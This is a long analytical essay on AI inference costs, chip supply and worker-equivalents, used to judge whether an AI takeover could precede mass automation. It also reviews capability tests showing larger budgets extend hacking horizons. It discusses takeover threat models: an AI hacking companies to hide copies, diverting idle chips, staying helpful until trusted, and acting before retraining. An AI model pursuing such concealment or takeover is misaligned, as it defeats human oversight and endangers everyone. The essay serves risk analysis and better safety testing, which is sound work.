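A cheap model that matches an older model's score on one test may still lack some of its abilities. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model in Roodman and Bye's example, with OpenAI's flagship from the previous quarter. Luna did better in 7 of 10 comparisons on practical and professional work, but on a test of recalling details from very long texts it scored 41.3% against the flagship's 81.5%. An employer who replaced the flagship with Luna because of a science score might find that it couldn't keep track of a long legal case.

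A firm can partly avoid this problem by using the expensive model only where the cheap one fails. Suppose 90% of a job, measured by what a person would charge for it, costs almost nothing to automate, and the remaining 10% needs a model that costs three times as much as a person. The whole job costs about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of the human price, so automation still pays. If the remaining 10% needs a model at 200 times the human price, the whole job costs about 20 times as much as a person. To match the human price, the difficult part must become 20 times cheaper, which takes about 14 months if prices fall 13-fold a year.

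Models may also have seen test questions during training, which would make them look more capable for their price than they are. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks the study could check. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate of the yearly price fall from about 40% to 29%. That difference could be due to chance. Two other statistical methods showed a larger difference that was less likely to be due to chance. If the same problem affects Epoch AI's benchmarks, the 13-fold figure overstates how fast prices fall, and the true lags are longer.

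Some costs of using an agent don't fall with the price of its model. An agent that writes code usually runs it on an isolated computer called a sandbox. *TideSand* reports that the sandbox accounted for 16% of total cost for GPT-6 Sol and 74% for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, when both worked at maximum effort on a set of agent tasks. Even if Luna's tokens were free, its total cost would fall by only about a quarter. But an ordinary server costs far less than a worker, so sandboxes are unlikely to cause much delay in AI becoming as cheap as people. They mainly limit how much cheaper it can get after that.

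### Scarce chips, and the difference between price and cost

The price of a capability could also stop falling, or rise, if chips were scarce. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. AI able to do most jobs would greatly increase that demand, and as in Restrepo's model, companies with more valuable uses for the chips could bid up the rent. If this doubled the price of chips every year, a 13-fold yearly fall in the capability's price would become 6.5-fold, and the lag for a starting ratio of 200 would grow from 2.1 years to 2.8. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues measured their rates when AI could replace only a small part of human labor, so those rates may not include much of this effect.

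Prices can also differ from what developers pay to run their models. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so some of the fall in price may come from subsidies. If the subsidies ended, prices could rise and delay parity. Conversely, when a company charges a premium for a new capability, the capability looks more expensive to run than it is.

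A developer using its own model pays only the cost of running it, while an employer has to pay the market price. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) calculates the full hourly cost of a chip by multiplying its price by 1.5 to cover the rest of the system, spreading the total over four years, and adding electricity and 25 cents an hour for operations. A $30,000 chip that uses one kilowatt costs about $1.64 an hour. Once the hardware is paid for, the owner spends only 35 cents an hour on electricity and operations. A developer with idle chips could therefore run a system for far less than an outside customer would pay, and so could a misaligned AI that had gained control of those chips.

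Running only a few copies, however, can raise the cost per token. A chip that handles many requests at once spreads its cost over all of them, while a chip that handles only a few wastes most of its capacity. The same paper cites a study in which output on identical H100 chips cost between $0.21 and $15.25 per million tokens, depending on how busy the chips were. That 73-fold difference equals about 20 months of price declines at 13-fold a year. AI doing office work for millions of customers would probably run near the cheap end of that range, but a handful of copies on their own hardware could be near the expensive end.

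## Estimates of how many copies could run and how many a takeover would need

A large budget is useful only if there are chips to spend it on, so the supply of chips limits both a takeover attempt and mass automation. How much it limits them depends on how many copies of an AI the available chips can run and how many copies each would need. Researchers have used several methods to estimate how many copies could run, with wide margins of error, but estimates of how many would be needed are mostly guesswork.

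### From chips to worker-equivalents

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could run 7 million worker-equivalents of GPT-5. It divided the number of tokens the model could generate in a day by the number equivalent to a day of human work, and estimated each number in two ways.

The top number, tokens per day, came from two methods. The first started with the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for inference. Epoch AI estimated that chips running a model reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed, so this hardware could do about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method used traffic. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and outside developers' use of the model might add a quarter as much again,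 for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

To estimate how many tokens equal one person's workday, Epoch AI first assumed that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day. At that rate, the same hardware could do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. The final estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million, combines both approaches.

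The second approach estimates software work better because it counts the tokens a model actually used. Its estimates may be too high or too low for other work. For example, GPT-5 translates a document with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

An older method divides the computing available by the computing power of a human brain, often put at 10¹⁵ operations a second. For OpenAI's hardware this gives about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of Epoch AI's figure. So if the first AI able to replace people in every job needed as much computing as a brain, it would use about 70 times as much computing per worker as GPT-5 did for the tasks it could do.

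### A thousand copies or 35 million workers

Dividing 7 million worker-equivalents by 480,000 chips gives about 15 per chip. If a far stronger system needed 1,000 times as much computing for each worker-equivalent, each would take about 69 chips, and a thousand would take about 69,000, or 14% of OpenAI's inference hardware in 2025. That multiple is at the low end of Kokotajlo's scenario, since his $10,000 an hour would be 1,000 to 10,000 times what GPT-5 cost for an hour's debugging.

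Replacing 35 million workers with the same system would take about 2.4 billion chips. The whole world had a little over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Even 35 million workers is only about a third of the number of knowledge workers in the United States, which Li and Bye (2026) put at 100 million in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

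The wide interval greatly changes how many chips the smaller project would need. If OpenAI's hardware could run only 400,000 worker-equivalents, a thousand copies of the stronger system would need 1.2 million chips, two and a half times what the company had for inference. If it could run 300 million, they would need 1,600 chips. But the larger project always takes 35,000 times as many chips as the smaller one, because it is assumed to need 35 million copies rather than a thousand. We can only learn from counting chips where a real stock of hardware falls between the two projects' requirements.

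That stock has grown quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed, and newer chips have improved more in memory and links than in speed. In an Nvidia test reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, compared with 1.4 on an older H200.

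A year after the first estimate, OpenAI could run about 32 million worker-equivalents of GPT-5 if its inference hardware grew at the same rates as the world's. It would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, each running about 26 worker-equivalents. A thousand copies of the stronger system would then need about 39,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the total.

A newer Epoch AI estimate covers the whole industry. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to estimate how many GB300-equivalents could be built from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each could run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the result as 30 million to 170 million agents running at once on frontier models, with 30 million to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. An agent running all 168 hours of the week works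 as many hours as about four employees on 40-hour weeks. Together, the agents would supply the hours of 140 million to 720 million full-time workers.

The table repeats the chip calculation for all three stocks of hardware.

| | OpenAI inference, October 2025 | The same, a year later | All chips shipped 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-equivalents at current running costs | 7 million | about 32 million | 140 to 720 million |
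| 1,000 copies of a system 1,000 times heavier | 14% of the chips | 3% | 0.14% to 0.7% |
| 35 million workers, same system | 5,000 times the chips | about 1,100 times | 49 to 250 times |
| 35 million workers at current running costs | 5 times the chips | 1.1 times | 5% to 25% |

The last column counts hours rather than finished work, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Li and Bye point out that agents work much faster than people but with varying quality. The column also assumes that every chip runs agents, but some may sit in warehouses until data centers are ready. A single company would have much less capacity. One with 15% of the chips, and 44% of those on inference, would have to give up 2% to 11% of its inference capacity to run the thousand copies.

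The bottom row weakens the argument that takeover comes first. If AI workers needed only as much computing as current frontier models, the chips shipped through 2027 could cover the hours of 35 million workers with capacity to spare. Hardware would prevent that replacement only if AI able to do the jobs needed more than about 4 to 20 times as much computing as a current frontier agent. By the older method, a system that needed as much computing as a brain would exceed that range, but one that improved on today's agents through better training alone might not.

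Some algebra shows what the comparison depends on. Let F be the number of worker-equivalents that all the chips could run at current costs, k the number of times heavier the new system is, s the share of the chips that a takeover attempt can use, and N the number of worker-equivalents it needs. The attempt fits on the hardware if

N × k ≤ s × F

and replacing 35 million workers fits if

35 million × k ≤ F

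For some values of k the attempt fits and the replacement doesn't, but only if

N < s × 35 million

A takeover attempt that could use 1% of the world's AI chips would be possible before there were enough chips to replace 35 million workers only if it needed fewer than 350,000 worker-equivalents. This threshold does not depend on F or k, so better estimates of how many agents a chip can run would not change it.

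### From training computers to copies

Some writers on takeover have in mind far more than 350,000. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made the best-known case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argued that AIs no smarter than people could still win by outnumbering them, whereas earlier arguments had mostly relied on an AI much smarter than people.

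He assumed, based on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that the first AI able to do roughly any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. Whoever built it could then use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run themselves more cheaply, until there were billions.

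*Counting AGIs*, a later review of such estimates, describes a similar calculation by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. He estimated that GPT-4 uses about 10¹² operations to generate a token, so the computers that trained it could produce 3 million tokens a second. If one person's work is equivalent to 10 tokens a second, those computers could run 300,000 copies.

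The number of copies that could run grows with each generation of models. The computing needed for training is proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, while the computing needed for each token depends on size alone. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, needs computers 100 times as powerful to finish training in the same time, but each token takes only ten times as much work. Those computers can therefore run ten times as many copies of the new model as the previous computers could run of the old one. Davidson used this reasoning to estimate 3 million copies for the next generation and 30 million for the one after.

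Heavy reasoning weakens this step considerably. Davidson's 10 tokens a second comes to 288,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, but GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of METR's tasks. At that rate, his 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would do the work of only 11,000 to 108,000 people. If the first AI able to do any remote job needed 1,000 times as much reasoning as Karnofsky assumed, his estimate of 300 million copies would fall to 300,000. That is still about the size of Google's workforce, and probably enough for a great deal of hacking and persuasion. But it is not comparable with the human population, so Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win through numbers alone would fail, at least until they got more hardware.

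Long tasks reduce the number of tokens the same chips can produce, because a model has to read back its stored working on everything that came before to write each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modeled this for all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, using the open model Kimi K2.6. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. An AI running a months-long conspiracy would have a lot to remember, though it could keep notes and reread only the parts it needed.

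Another objection is that the company would want the computers for other work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a company will train a digital researcher on a large cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies, when the aim is to keep improving the AI. The most detailed breakdown of how a company would use its chips is in Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written to support AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. In the last quarter of 2027, Dean's leading company uses 35% of its computing for experiments, 22% for generating training data, 20% for training and only 6% for running AI researchers. The company doesn't run more AI researchers because they would have too few chips for their experiments.

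So the objection is right about priorities, but 6% of the company's chips could still run many copies. Dean's table puts the number at 600,000, each producing 430 tokens a second, which the forecast's summary rounds up to about a million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought. The 600,000 copies would generate about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's daily estimate for all of GPT-5 in 2025. A thousand of them would use about 0.01% of the company's chips.

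Those numbers depend on the AI coming to need little compute to run. Dean assumes that during 2027 better algorithms will shrink the leading model to a fifth of its size while it goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. If each copy of the final system instead needed 1,000 times as much compute as Dean assumes, the same 6% would run only 600 copies. Dean calls the allocation of chips a best guess but considers the forecast of total production better informed. That forecast has been fairly close so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and The Decoder reported about 15 million.

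Dean's forecast also shows why the number of copies can be misleading. A company with a thousand of the chips Dean expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or spread the model across more of the chips and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth. The 1,000 faster copies might still be much more useful for a takeover plan whose steps have to happen in order.

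Demand for chips affects how many copies of itself an AI could run without anyone noticing. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, which suggests a shortage. Diverting 14% of a company's inference chips would be even harder to hide while customers were waiting for capacity. By October, Li and Bye thought a glut was also possible. If a fifth of the computing in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, but if the recent trend continues, revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A glut would leave idle chips for a misaligned AI to use, but it would also push down the price of AI labor and bring mass automation closer.

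### Few copies or many

Published estimates of how many copies a takeover would need range from one to billions, and each depends on the takeover scenario it assumes. None is based on measurement, because nobody has observed a takeover and no test resembles one closely enough to scale up from.

Kokotajlo's political route needs only enough copies to advise people who already control an army and a treasury, which might be ten or even one. With 1% of the chips shipped through 2027, ten such worker-equivalents could each use at least 140,000 times as much computing as a current frontier agent, so running costs hardly limit this route. The difficulty is that the AI has to be persuasive enough to keep its patrons' trust for as long as the plan takes, and more copies wouldn't help much if it isn't.

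Karnofsky's route needs many copies because he deliberately gives the AIs no advantage in skill. People could respond to a revolt by shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or hack a company's systems so that the copies appear to be working hard. From there they would develop weapons, take over other computers and build up equipment until they could defeat everyone else.

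In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expected hundreds of millions of copies to be available, and he offered that number as clearly enough for a takeover, not as the minimum. He also thought a "relatively modest amount of property" would be sufficient once it was safe from shutdown. His figure therefore doesn't rule out a takeover with fewer copies or show that one would work.

The two routes partly trade quality against quantity, but nobody knows how many extra copies would make up for lower ability. Extra copies don't turn a mediocre strategist into a good one, but a thousand average programmers can search for security holes in a thousand different programs. Hacking, fraud and recruiting are easy to divide among copies in this way, but deciding when to strike is not. If a tenth of the work in a plan has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish the plan more than ten times faster than one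 copy could. Limits on parallel work could also hold back research progress, even with millions of virtual researchers, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

A takeover that needs more copies is also harder to coordinate. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be in getting different AIs at different companies to work together. A plan that needs a large share of the world's chips probably can't avoid this problem, while one that fits on a single company's hardware mostly can.

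### Factories, robots and power

An AI needs electricity, replacement chips and people or machines to maintain its data centers. The number of copies a takeover would need depends more on whether the AI has to supply that labor itself than on anything else about the plan.

An AI that took power through a coup wouldn't need enough copies to replace human workers. Power station staff and chip engineers would keep going to work, as they have under most new governments, and they might not know that an AI was behind the coup. The AI would depend on their labor, but rulers have always depended on their subjects' labor, and that has rarely been enough to remove them. If control of a government counts as control that people can't reverse, a few copies might be enough.

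An AI that planned to kill or imprison most people, or to be safe from a general strike, would need its own industry. Suppose mining, power, chipmaking and robot repair together took the labor of 10 million people, which may be far too low. If the AI used 1,000 times as much computing power as current agents, the thinking alone would need 14 to 71 times all the chips shipped through 2027. Even at 46 cents per worker-hour, $10 billion would pay for only 90 days of this work, which is not long enough to build a chip factory. By the time this route became affordable, AI labor would already be much cheaper than human labor, so mass automation of computer work would become profitable first.

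The AI might save money by using a few expensive copies to plan and cheap models for routine work. Li and Bye estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. But if cheap models could run a mine or a power station without people, employers could use them for the same jobs. The physical work would also take millions of robots, which more inference chips can't replace.

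Karnofsky thinks people will probably build most of this themselves. In the scenario he considers most likely, companies deploy AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and AIs end up operating vehicles, factories and perhaps military drones. The AIs behave well until they are in a position to win, and only then turn on people. In this scenario, automation comes before the takeover and supplies the means for it. Karnofsky thinks the situation may be more dangerous in many ways if people create few AIs, because a single AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space.

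In the 80,000 Hours interview he went further and suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing. If it is helpful and honest for long enough, people will give it more and more responsibility until it writes nearly everyone's code and everyone trusts it. An AI that could already attempt a takeover with a few expensive copies would have a reason to wait for cheap ones, since its chances would improve as it spread. The attempt could therefore come years after K, the date when takeover first becomes possible, and after many people had lost their jobs. But the AI might also have reasons to hurry, such as a rival AI or a developer about to retrain it.

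## Tests and cases in which heavy spending brought a capability early

A few expensive copies could attempt a takeover early only if heavy spending gives a model abilities it lacks on an ordinary budget. Researchers can test this by running one model on the same problems with increasing amounts of computing power. AI companies have also spent large sums on single problems, and in a few cases the cost is known.

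### The same models with larger budgets

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the broadest of these experiments. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than most tests allow. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released three of the models between May 2025 and March 2026.

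Each model had ten runs at every task, with up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. When the model's working grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts. A run ended early if a separate model judged three answers in a row to be effectively the same. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level.

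| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
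| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

Most failed runs still had tokens left. Even when the software told the model that its answers were wrong, 99% of failures on SWE-Bench Pro and 86% on FrontierMath ended because the model kept repeating itself. A larger budget would have helped these runs only if the model had eventually tried something new. On Terminal-Bench, however, about 39% of failures used up the whole budget, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

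### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, solving them more consistently, or solving tasks the older model couldn't solve at all. McFadyen and colleagues call these efficiency, reliability and reach, and count a task as within a model's reach if at least two separate runs solve it.

For this comparison they added 71 hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks, better reliability on five and better efficiency on four. Reach grew most on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises, especially on the harder tasks.

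Besides being more efficient, newer models could do things that older ones could not do at any budget tested, so even a rich buyer may have to wait for the next release. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. The date K, when a takeover first becomes possible, therefore probably depends on both when a good enough model arrives and how much someone will spend.

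The experiment also helps show whether to run more copies or let each copy think longer. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a success if any of the ten solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the rate by only three percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs.

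### How much time a larger budget buys

AISI also measured how the token budget changes a model's time horizon on hacking exercises, defined as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

With the smaller budget, horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so spending 20 times as much produced the longer horizon about a year earlier.

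The table compares these budgets with the pay of an expert at $120 an hour. The AI costs are based on November 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than GPT-6 Astra. They are ranges because a million tokens cost 40 cents if they are all cached input and $40 if they are all output. The last row assumes that another 20-fold increase would have the same effect as the one AISI measured.

| Tokens per task | Time horizon | Head start | AI cost | Expert's pay |
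|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | none | $1 to $100 | $240 |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 13 months | $20 to $2,000 | $1,680 |
| 1 billion | about 98 hours | 26 months | $400 to $40,000 | about $11,800 |

The last row is speculative, but AISI cites one result that fits it. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken an engineer weeks.

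Agents constantly reread their earlier work, so the real costs are probably well below the top of each range. A buyer could then get abilities a year or more early and still pay less than an expert would charge. AISI also found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Much of the extra spending therefore goes toward longer jobs, as Greenblatt argued, and does not make AI more expensive relative to people.

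Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that larger budgets also helped in attacks with many steps, and made the differences between models clearer. In a passage that METR quotes, they attribute newer models' improvement to both better use of tokens and deeper specialist skill. This is compatible with the results of McFadyen and colleagues, who found one of their largest efficiency gains on hacking exercises.

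One such scenario, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models leveled off before the 100-million-token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently lacked the skill to get further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

### A $100,000 attack on a signature scheme

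In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US government standard. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices.

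Several copies of the model worked together, reading published research, running calculations and exchanging messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea too early, and another found a way to make it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. They mostly gave advice on organizing the project.

The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. The larger versions are still impractical to attack (The Hacker News, 2026), but doubling the key size to restore their security would remove much of the reason to use HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

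Together, the agents cost about $1,670 an hour, 56 times the $30 an hour that a clerk earns. Nobody would pay that to have invoices entered, but $100,000 may be well worth paying for a single result that experts had missed, and the expense would be trivial for a government that wanted to forge a rival's signatures. At the same hourly rate, a 90-day project would cost $3.6 million. A price far above ordinary wages did not deter a buyer who needed only one success, as the argument for an early takeover predicts.

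But a clerk could not have found the attack, and $100,000 pays for only about 830 hours of a specialist's work at $120 an hour, or about five months full time. If a specialist would have needed longer than that, the AI was already cheaper than a person for this job.

Nobody knows how long a specialist would have needed. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, points out that HAWK's designers knew most of what went into the attack. Cryptography Engineering (2026) likewise describes it as a very thorough use of known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. A team including the cryptographer Cong Ling had published a related method earlier in the year. In June the team proposed another attack, but it relied on an assumption that turned out to be false. Ling wrote that AI had outpaced the team both times.

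People were close, but their labor was expensive. Four researchers paid $120 an hour would cost more than $100,000 after about six weeks, and Ling's team and HAWK's reviewers had probably spent far longer than that between them. The AI probably cost less than the people did, so the HAWK case is weak evidence that new capabilities start out more expensive than labor.

The $100,000 does not include projects that failed. If Anthropic had tried ten schemes at the same price and broken one, the success would have cost $1 million, counting the failures. Anthropic describes its published attacks as the strongest it has found, so they are a selected sample. They weren't a fluke, though, since Mythos Preview also found a practical attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and a separate team attacked HAWK by another route using GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate.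 Not Your Encryption* (2026).

Checking a result can add a lot to its cost. The HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic spent about another $100,000 on an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but that attack is far too slow to test by running it. The model found the method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. At $120 an hour, their time would add about $40,000.

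### A geometry problem from 1946

Another case of spending on a single result is in mathematics. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the largest possible number to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero, and a mathematician later showed that δ can be 0.014.

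OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this was one it solved. OpenAI hadn't built the model for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular. Afterward, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute.

A curve like this is more useful than an average benchmark score to someone with a single goal. If one run had a 2% chance of finding a proof, 150 independent runs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Mathematicians could discard the failures, losing only the time spent checking them. But OpenAI drew its curve for a problem it already knew its model could solve, so the curve can't show how often heavy spending on an unsolved problem succeeds. OpenAI did not give a dollar cost in the announcement, so the announcement alone doesn't show how the cost compares with a mathematician's pay.

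### Puzzles at 900 times the human price

The best-documented case of AI costing more than people is from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 took ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

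The smaller run cost $26 a puzzle and the larger one $4,560, or about 5 and 900 times the roughly $5 that ARC Prize could pay a person. (Ord's figure of about $30,000 was higher, probably because ARC Prize was then using an older model's prices.) No employer would have used o3 to do puzzles at either price, but anyone who needed the higher score in 2024 could have bought it.

The spending helped only because o3 was a new kind of model. ARC Prize argued that GPT-4 could not have produced these results with any amount of extra computing. Even o3's most expensive run failed on about 9% of a separate public set of puzzles, many of them easy for people.

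By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on the same test at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible. If that means less than $5 a puzzle, AI took no more than about 19 months to match the human cost. At the 13-fold yearly fall Roodman estimated, closing a 900-fold gap would have taken 2.7 years, so this price fell unusually fast.

On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a better model mattered more than a larger budget. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting in the setup where it reached 99.9%. ARC Prize reports that the most expensive of those runs, at $23,457, had the lowest score.

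### Which takeover skills money could bring forward

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more answers raised their scores by 25 points when the software showed them which answers were wrong, but by only 9 points when it didn't.

Hacking gives this kind of feedback, because an attempt to break into a computer usually either works or fails. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on the hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Heavy spending could therefore bring forward the part of Karnofsky's scenario where AIs break into companies' systems and take over their servers.

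An AI trying to persuade officials, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, would get slower and less reliable feedback. None of the seven benchmarks tests persuasion. The closest is probably HealthBench, which scores advice given in conversation. All six models' scores on it leveled off within the usual budget. Submitting several answers raised the best score, but the models often followed a good answer with a worse one, so an adviser without a grader might not know which to use. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat curve could reflect their software or the automated grader rather than a real limit.

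If extra computing improves advice so little, a political takeover would have to wait for a more persuasive model, whatever the budget. A plan that needed both hacking and persuasion would have to wait just as long, because money would speed up only the hacking.

These comparisons fall far short of measuring takeover capability. The longest tasks would take a person weeks, and none of them shows whether an AI could hide a plan for months, respond to opponents who change their tactics, or keep power after gaining it.

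### Safety tests on a customer's budget

Safety tests often limit spending on each task. A test with a limit that suits an ordinary customer can miss capabilities that a government or an AI company could get from the same model by spending more. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than hacking tests typically allow.

If a developer had promised stronger security for any model that can reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks, the token budget would determine whether the best models in AISI's study met that threshold. Their horizon would be two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

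AISI also found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A government testing models with the smaller budget would underestimate both what they can do now and how quickly they are improving.

Because prices are falling, a test with a large budget is partly a forecast of what most customers will be able to afford the following year. If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that uses 50 million tokens will cost as much in about 14 months as work that uses 2.5 million tokens costs today.

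Thorough testing is expensive. Giving one model five runs at each of AISI's 71 hacking exercises, with 50 million tokens a run, could use almost 18 billion tokens, which would cost between about $7,000 and $700,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. No tester could routinely spend the $216 million in the earlier example of a takeover attempt. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to find the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Such predictions should work better where scores rise smoothly than where a plan depends on one skill that appears suddenly.

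Mythos Preview was still unreleased when Anthropic announced the HAWK attack, so testing it just before a public launch would have been too late to give warning of what the company could already do with it. To get an earlier warning, a developer would have to run high-budget tests before using a model heavily inside the company.

A large budget may still not be enough. In Anthropic's first runs on AES, Mythos Preview stopped and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. It found the improved attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. A tester who accepted the first response would have recorded that the model couldn't find the attack, with most of the $100,000 unspent.

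## What companies pay for AI and whether workers are displaced

Woodruff estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as a person on software tasks. This seems to conflict with reports from a few companies in 2026 that their AI bills had exceeded their budgets and, in some cases, what they paid their employees.

### Bills larger than pay

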